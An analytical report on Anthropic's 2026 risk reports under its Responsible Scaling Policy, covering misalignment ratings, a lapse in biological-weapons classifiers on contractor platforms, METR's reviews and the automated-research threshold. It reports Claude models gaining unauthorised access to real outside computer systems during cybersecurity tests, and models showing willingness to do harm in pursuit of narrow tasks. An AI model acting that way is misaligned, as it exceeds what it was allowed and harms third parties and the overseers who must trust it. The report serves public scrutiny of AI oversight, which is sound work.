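Anthropic next has to explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. The February report has about four pages on the benefits of operating a frontier AI company, which include promoting especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical, and informing the world about the technology. Most of these benefits would be hard to credit to any one model. The company concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low.

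That conclusion is hard to check from the summary, which gives the ratings in words rather than numbers. Some people would call a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people a low risk, but it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, and the benefits would have to be correspondingly large. Readers who don't know whether "low" includes risks of that size can't weigh the risks against the benefits themselves.

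Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and other employees look for gaps and weak reasoning. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. Afterwards, they share their decisions, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The board and the LTBT have to approve the report only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

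### Why the misalignment rating rose

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It had used "very low" in both sabotage reports, the February risk report, and the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. On 30 July the company had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the test set-up had connected them to the internet. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own tests, in which Mythos 5 took a series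 of unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Both announcements came after the coverage date, so a report limited to what Anthropic knew on 15 July could have kept the lower rating. Anthropic deserves some credit for including them.

The first three incidents were partly a security failure, because the test was misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identifies motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as problems with the models' behaviour. Neither problem requires a model to have the consistent, hidden goals that the February argument focused on. The recommendation on misaligned AI covers such behaviour, because its threshold includes sabotage that an AI system commits inadvertently.

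Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, after its first search had missed some of the relevant transcripts. The incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February risk report. Anthropic therefore didn't know about one of the more serious things an early version had done when it described its investigation of Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, which makes it less likely that many more remain undiscovered.

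The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its existing arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but raised the rating to "low" because it was less sure of them. Under the recommendation, a developer should have a strong argument that its AI will not commit catastrophic sabotage. That argument is weaker if the developer has become less willing to rely on it, even if the actual danger has not changed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published after the report, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for the same reason.

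An unusual part of the August report disclosed that the decision was controversial inside the company. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or omitted anything. The model wrote its review in 24 minutes. It described the section as candid and largely faithful, and noted that senior staff had argued on both sides about the rating. It also criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and pointed out that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. These failures let some test material into the training data, which could make the tests less informative. Another criticism concerned a redaction. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway, adding that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail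 if it had had more time.

A Claude model assessing a report on Claude models has a conflict of interest, as the review acknowledged at the start. The review's favourable comments therefore deserve little weight, but its criticisms are more useful, particularly because Anthropic accepted them.

### The missing biological-weapons filters

The August report also corrected the February conclusion on non-novel weapons. Anthropic already treated its strongest models as having crossed the threshold for these weapons, so the important question was whether it met the recommended standard, chiefly by restricting what the models did or detecting misuse quickly.

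The February report rated the risk as very low but not negligible, based on the ASL-3 protections. These included classifiers and "manual vetting of users" whom the company had exempted from the classifiers.

That description was wrong about the contractors Anthropic pays, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. The classifiers did not run on these conversations for the eleven months to April 2026 because, The Next Web reports, a setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers this threshold is about.

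So the contractors were exempt from the classifiers without the vetting that the February report described, and the company had no record that would have let it detect misuse quickly. Anthropic later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The mistake in February was leaving out a way of reaching the models, not misjudging the evidence, and a careful reader of the report could not have detected the omission.

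Whether the gap also breached the recommendation is debatable. The recommendation for non-novel weapons refers to "product surfaces", and a platform for paid contractors is arguably not a product. The row on automated research is the only one where the RSP explicitly requires developers to consider contractors and internal tools with fewer restrictions. But the weapons recommendation is meant to stop small groups from getting dangerous help, and that help would be just as useful to an attacker if it came from a contractor platform. A regulator applying the standard would probably want the wording to cover both products and contractor platforms.

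After discovering the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything that people had written to the models during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same infrastructure.
- About 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read 30 of these, chosen at random.
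- Staff read all of the remaining 62.

They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The review is good evidence that misuse was not common, but weaker evidence that there was none. If just one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the right conversations.

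Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". This was reasonable even though the company had found no harm, because a risk rating should reflect what could have happened. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery had increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". In another incident involving the same platforms, an outsider reported in April that a few contractors had used a flaw to get access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this access included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it and says that no one took model weights or customer data.

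The RSP probably helped reveal the filter gap, since it requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the mitigations described in earlier reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind. He found some of the new information alarming, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. He approves on the assumption that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst problems.

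### METR's review of the misalignment section

On 20 October, METR published an assessment of the August report's section on misaligned AI. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic commented on the review before publication, and METR made minor changes in response but did not alter its conclusions.

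METR's agreement about the level of risk is reassuring, but it does not show that Anthropic meets its own recommendation. The recommendation asks for a strong argument, and a developer could reach the right answer by a questionable method. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can test its reasoning, but they are unlikely to find anything the company has overlooked. A similar review in February would almost certainly have missed the contractors' unfiltered conversations, because Anthropic did not yet know about them.

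## How the threshold for automated AI research is defined

The fourth row of Anthropic's table covers automated research in fields such as robotics, weapons development and AI itself, where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic has defined a measurable threshold only for AI research. It explains that this work probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, and that ability in it is easier to assess than in the other fields.

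### Why AI research has its own threshold

AI research differs from the other fields because it produces better AI. If models sped up the work on their successors enough, a company might go from a model that gives little help with novel weapons to one that replaces a world-leading specialist before it had prepared the mitigations. Every other threat in the table could arrive sooner, and several could arrive at once. When Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, it similarly warned that rapid, unpredictable advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks.

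*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) distinguishes the risks of rapid progress from those of automation. Competition may push companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents, which could make human oversight less effective. The two risks are related, but a company could face one without the other, for example if it doubled its pace by hiring more people or automated most of its research without speeding up.

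AI research can stand in for the other fields only if it is automated before them or at the same time. So far, that assumption seems to hold. According to Mowshowitz, one person whom Anthropic interviewed for its August risk report estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%, and people in biotechnology pointed to physical bottlenecks. Mowshowitz expects other fields to lag behind AI research, except perhaps narrow ones such as mathematics. The assumption would fail if a specialised model transformed weapons design without being much use to AI researchers. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it hoped to develop measures for other fields over time, but that sentence is missing from version 3.4.

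### Full substitution and dramatic acceleration

A developer can reach the threshold in version 3.4 in either of two ways. One is full substitution, which means Anthropic's models could replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" for at most five times what those employees cost. As a hypothetical example, if the employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would meet the threshold. The threshold depends on what the models could do, so Anthropic could reach it without dismissing anyone.

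The word "entire" makes this route demanding. Models that did everything except choose which projects to pursue would not qualify, even if they had transformed how the company worked. The other route, "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automated research, could still catch such models. It has four conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
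2. The rate is also double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has observed without such contributions. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
3. Automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
4. As a result, if the trend continues, it "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

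These conditions require different amounts of evidence. Anthropic can use a forecast to establish the doubling, without waiting for a full year of data. Automation only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, but further acceleration has to be likely.

Of the two baselines, the fastest past rate is easier to check because it is a matter of record, although people might dispute when AI's contributions became significant. Nobody can observe how fast researchers would progress today without AI, and estimating it will become harder as fewer of them work without it.

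Anthropic does not specify whose progress counts toward the threshold. The 2025 wording referred to the world's most capable model, whoever had built it. The current wording mentions only "AI aggregate capabilities", which could mean the whole field or Anthropic's own models. If a competitor automated its research first and pulled ahead, the threshold might be met under the first reading but not the second.

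### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic measures a year's progress as an effective scale-up, which multiplies growth in computing power by gains in algorithmic efficiency. In its example of a baseline year, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9×. Doubling the rate means making two such years of progress in one. Yearly gains multiply, so this is a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81×.

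AI researchers can improve algorithms more easily than they can produce extra chips. If computing power still grew only 3× in the year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81×. That much improvement normally takes three years, so automation would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

Anthropic also points out that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. As a toy example, suppose researchers become twice as productive but have no more computing power for experiments than they otherwise would. Suppose also that this limit makes the pace of algorithmic progress rise only with the square root of their productivity. The pace would then increase by about 41%, and algorithms would become 4.7 times as efficient in a year instead of 3 times.

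| Toy case | Computing power | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective scale-up | Years of baseline progress in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Productivity doubles, but experiments are a bottleneck | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Productivity doubles, with no bottleneck | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Double the overall rate | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

The square root is an invented assumption. Under it, researchers would have to become nine times as productive to reach 81×. The row with no bottleneck doesn't depend on that assumption. Even if doubling productivity doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the overall rate would rise by only 50%, because computing power would grow no faster.

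Individual employees' output is therefore weak evidence about the threshold. In a blog post reported by Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But code is only one input to a better model, and some of the extra code may be for work that nobody would have thought worth doing by hand.

### From two levels to one

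Anthropic has rewritten the threshold several times. In version 2.1 of the RSP, from March 2025, it split the original threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. A model reached the upper level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which required at least ASL-4 security.

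The upper level already meant two years of progress in one, with early 2018 to early 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic roughly estimated that computing power for frontier models had grown 4.2× a year, algorithmic efficiency 2.8×, and improvements made after the main training run another 3×. Multiplied together, these give about 35× a year. Two years of progress at that rate is 35 squared, or 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×. The newer figure of 9× a year, which is an illustration and not a revised estimate, gives only 81×. Because the baseline is squared, any disagreement about it becomes a much bigger disagreement about where the threshold lies.

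At first, Anthropic could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model could do those tasks, the company had to test for the thresholds themselves. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 without that threshold.

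Removing the lower level probably did little to lighten Anthropic's immediate obligations. Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections, and its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 served much the same purpose as the affirmative case. The row on misaligned AI also covers much of the same concern. But the public lost a fairly intuitive milestone, because Anthropic no longer has to determine whether a model can replace a junior researcher. In version 3.0, Anthropic suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, although it had just removed an earlier threshold that had proved hard to measure.

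### The clarification in version 3.1

In version 3.0, a model crossed the remaining threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, effective 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. Anthropic also added the example of 9× and 81×, and the route based on full substitution.

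It also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. The new baseline had to be estimated because it described something that had not happened, whereas the old one was a fixed historical period. On its website, Anthropic called the update minor and said it did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the version 3.1 changelog, it described the changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold that better reflected what it had intended.

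Version 3.1 was not more lenient in every respect. Full substitution gave a model another way to cross the threshold, although the rejected reading about productivity would have been much easier to satisfy. The new baseline could have raised or lowered the threshold, depending on how fast Anthropic thought people would progress without AI.

### When AI doubles the pace but progress stays flat

In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its models would not cross the threshold if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. This case had come up in discussion. The new version added the comparison with the fastest past rate and requires further acceleration to be likely, whereas version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to it.

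Suppose the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much was 9× a year. Chips then become scarce and the easier discoveries run out, so researchers working without AI would manage only 3× a year. That is half the old rate, because it would take them two years to make 9× progress. With AI's help, they still manage 9× a year. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but a graph of AI capabilities would show no acceleration.

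Under version 3.1, progress was compared only with the 3× expected without AI, so this would have counted as a doubling. Anthropic would still have had to judge whether the trend could lead to greater acceleration. Under version 3.4, progress would also have to reach 81×, twice the fastest past rate, so the models would not cross the threshold by this route. Anthropic reasons that if the other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, there may be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue unchanged.

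This answer is reasonable if the danger is that progress becomes too fast for companies and governments to handle. It is less reassuring about automation itself, because in the example AI accounts for half of all progress and people may have little effective oversight of its research. The row on misaligned AI would probably apply, but the company plan in that row is only to report on the risk.

The slowdown might also be temporary. If the other obstacles disappeared and AI continued to double the pace, progress would rise from 9× to 81× a year. The threshold includes doublings that Anthropic expects, so Anthropic could count this one before it happened, but only if it predicted the change.

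### The objection that the yardstick moves

A company can avoid announcing that its models have crossed a threshold if it can change the threshold as they approach it. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and other frontier developers to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He objects that commitments are supposed to hold even when the company thinks a case should not count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to count it.

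He wants the bar for changing the rules to be much higher, especially when a decision is pending. He would not forbid changes altogether, because companies would then write only lenient rules. He objects to the general practice rather than to the new wording on AI research, which he calls harder to parse "but fine".

Anthropic replies that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors, and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The history of the wording supports this, since readers found two meanings in version 3.0 and the flat-rate example is a real problem that Anthropic's earlier definition had not settled. Anthropic also published its reasons, so outsiders can dispute them.

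The July revision narrowed the acceleration route. Some cases that met the old conditions no longer qualify, and no new cases do. The full-substitution route did not change. A company correcting honest mistakes would sometimes find that it had set the threshold too high and lower it, as Anthropic arguably did when it added the full-substitution route in April.

Anthropic's account of the threshold's purpose also weakens the case for tightening it. In the August report, which Mowshowitz quotes, the company calls the threshold "a potential early warning". The danger it considers most acute is an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. With a baseline of 9×, doubling the rate of progress would give 81×, well below that range. With the 2025 baseline of 35×, doubling the rate would reach about the bottom of the range, if Anthropic counts scale-up the same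 way. An early warning should be sensitive, even if that means some false alarms, and the flat-rate case might be worth a warning even if progress never accelerated.

The timing adds to the suspicion, because version 3.4 took effect only a week before 15 July, the coverage date of the August report. Anthropic concluded in that report that its models had not reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the wording to get that result, and its models might have been below the threshold under version 3.1 too. A developer that changes a threshold so close to an assessment could make its motives easier to judge by publishing the result under both wordings.

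## How evidence was weighed against the automated-research threshold in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models were well short of the automated-research threshold. In November, it told prospective investors that its models had met the threshold. Anthropic reworded the threshold twice in between, but measurement was the bigger difficulty. Its tests stopped showing differences between strong models, so it had to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research.

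### The February case

Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, took up about five pages of the February risk report. Anthropic believed that the model was not close to automating all the work of AI research, and therefore rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. It thought the rating would still hold if every developer had similar models and practices. It gave five pieces of evidence:

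- On a benchmark of software engineering problems called SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of the 45 hard problems on average.
- On an internal set of tests in which models improve machine-learning code and train small models, it got the top score, or close to it, on most tasks.
- On another internal set, based partly on scaled-down versions of projects by Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided in advance that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.
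- In a survey of 16 technical staff, according to Anthropic, nobody believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.
- Anthropic's charts of its models' progress suggested a fairly steady pace over the past year or so, but it had low confidence in them.

The two sets of internal tests no longer supported the conclusion. A score of 0.613 was slightly too high for Anthropic to use the test to rule out that the model matched a junior researcher, though it didn't prove that the model did. Anthropic therefore had to rely mostly on the survey.

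Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. They said the model could not manage an ambiguous task by itself for a week and knew too little about the organisation to decide what mattered most. But they estimated that it had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

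The threshold covered dramatic acceleration even without full automation, so Anthropic also needed evidence about the pace of progress. The only such evidence it had was the charts, in which it had little confidence. It concluded that its models were below the threshold and that the mitigations it recommended to the industry therefore did not apply.

### METR's objections in May

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* focuses on the survey of 16 staff. The most reassuring answer they could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming a replacement within three months. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, which most people would not call very low, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

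The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff were told in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey as a main input for "ruling out or in" the next level of safeguards, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had found in its own randomised trials that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work.

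Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. After contacting them, Anthropic said they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. However, Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, so it could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. One of the five never directly answered the question. In the original version of its review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no".

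METR's most important criticism was about the argument itself, because AI might dramatically accelerate research even if it could not fully automate it. METR gave the example of AI systems that did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose the overall direction. Such systems would fail Anthropic's test for full automation but could still make progress much faster. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, though it thought doing so was probably right.

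Evidence from outside the report persuaded METR, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model largely automating any dangerous field of research. Public use provides good evidence about Opus 4.6, but developers can't have such evidence before they release a model, or at all for a model they keep internal. METR recommended a larger and more neutral survey with an option such as "less than 1%". It also suggested tracking leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which can show a change in pace before finished models do.

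### Productivity figures in the spring

Anthropic published more striking figures over the following months. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also regularly tests how much faster each new model can make a piece of training code run. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

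None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that the eightfold rise in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A claim that Mythos Preview had made Anthropic staff four times as productive was also debated. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, interprets this as meaning that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

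### August: just under a factor of two

By the August risk report, Anthropic could no longer rely on its most concrete tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as writing that the tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once models get nearly full marks on a test, a better model can barely score higher.

The size of the internal Model 2's lead varied across the remaining measures. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. But it was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many benchmarks into a single score.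 Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the full range of general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, a general index could miss the improvements that matter most to this threshold, since a model does not need to be good at everything to speed up AI research.

Anthropic therefore relied more on estimates of pace. AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company was fairly confident that AI had not caused the acceleration in 2025, but thought its models had been a key factor in maintaining the high pace up to 15 July, the coverage date.

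*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the report was less reassuring. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used one of the leading indicators in the private version to calculate that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

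In its review of 5 November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR is right about the wording. In Anthropic's 9× and 81× illustration, a pace of 1.97 would correspond to about 76×, and a full doubling to 81×. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those apart, so it was misleading to say only which side of the threshold the estimate fell on. Readers of the public version could reasonably have thought the estimate was a factor of 1.3.

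Even if everyone had accepted the factor of 1.97, it would not have been enough to show that the threshold had been crossed, because the July wording also has conditions about the cause of the doubling and the likelihood of further acceleration. The researchers who leaned toward thinking it had not been crossed could have agreed about the pace but disagreed about those conditions. Or they could have believed, as Anthropic did, that the estimate was probably too high.

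### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out a much larger study alongside this review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

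The study went much further than METR's usual checks before a release. In one such check, METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

For the main estimate, METR compared how quickly AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. For instance, if the best score had been rising by 10 points a year and then began rising by 19, the pace would have increased by a factor of 1.9. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and could place them on the same timeline as the public models by using the date on which most employees got access.

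| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence too | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

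The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks. These affect how much each improvement counts in the index. A rise from 5% to 15% on a very hard test could count the same as a rise from 50% to 60% on an easy one, or much more. Brinsa writes that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the data alone give little reason to prefer 1.9 to several of the other figures.

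The figure of 1.4 has a more specific problem. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The internal models made a lasting change in pace look more likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) says that one could argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but not once the newer internal models are included. He adds that these models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent system card for a Claude Haiku model. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the figure at 1.5 or more.

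The private report implied a figure of 1.97 in July, and METR estimated 1.9 in October. METR took the July figure from a leading indicator and the October figure from the scores of finished models, so the difference between them doesn't show that research slowed.

Some people on METR's team did not share the main conclusion. But Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it probably did not just confirm what it already believed. The larger limitation is that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Anthropic's threshold refers to the aggregate capabilities of AI, which presumably include open-ended work.

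### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this figure a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

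The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw "signs of life". The acceleration came mainly from people working with AI, which was close to the possibility METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in May.

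Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also estimated how much AI must be helping researchers, in three steps:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for uncertainty about AI's share and uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
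2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If their labour and that computing power are about equally important, the gain in labour has to be roughly the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate to about 10 times.

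Anthropic's staff had given a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly close. But people answered the polls with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR's earlier criticism of staff surveys applies at least as strongly to these polls. The match also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments limited progress more than labour did, the same doubling of progress would require a larger gain in labour.

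The 80% estimate makes it harder to be sure that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Suppose AI progress has risen from one unit a year to two, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 units a year, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The threshold requires double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet the threshold. This is higher than METR's central estimate but within the range that would not surprise METR.

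That calculation could also make AI's effect look too small. The old pace probably included some help from AI, and researchers working without it today might progress more slowly than they did in 2024 because the easier discoveries have already been made. If the pace without AI would now be one unit a year, the same two units would count as a doubling. Whether Anthropic had met this condition therefore depends on how fast its researchers would have progressed without AI.

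The threshold's other baseline is the fastest extended rate before AI helped much. METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but warned that this period may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period was faster, Anthropic could be moving twice as fast as METR's baseline and still fall short of the threshold.

Cotra's conclusion is plausible, particularly if the unpublished evidence is as strong as METR implies. But the public numbers do not establish it, because they fit a company that had already crossed the threshold about as well as one that was close to it.

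### What the redactions hide

Readers have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they were free to share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

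The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, all of which would help answer questions the AECI leaves open. Estimates of algorithmic progress could show whether research itself had sped up, separately from benchmark scores. Details of bottlenecks would help outsiders judge whether acceleration was likely to continue, which is one of the threshold's conditions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot see most of the reasons for that conclusion.

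METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

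### The share-offering documents

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to file a prospectus describing its business and risks. It filed the first version on 26 October and amended it twice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions.

In October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its development until after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The February risk report may be an example. Anthropic thought then that progress had been fairly steady, but METR later estimated a much faster pace from October 2025 onwards.

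On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It was still assessing the data and considering what the determination meant.

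The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, one day earlier. In it, Anthropic says it does not think the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers.

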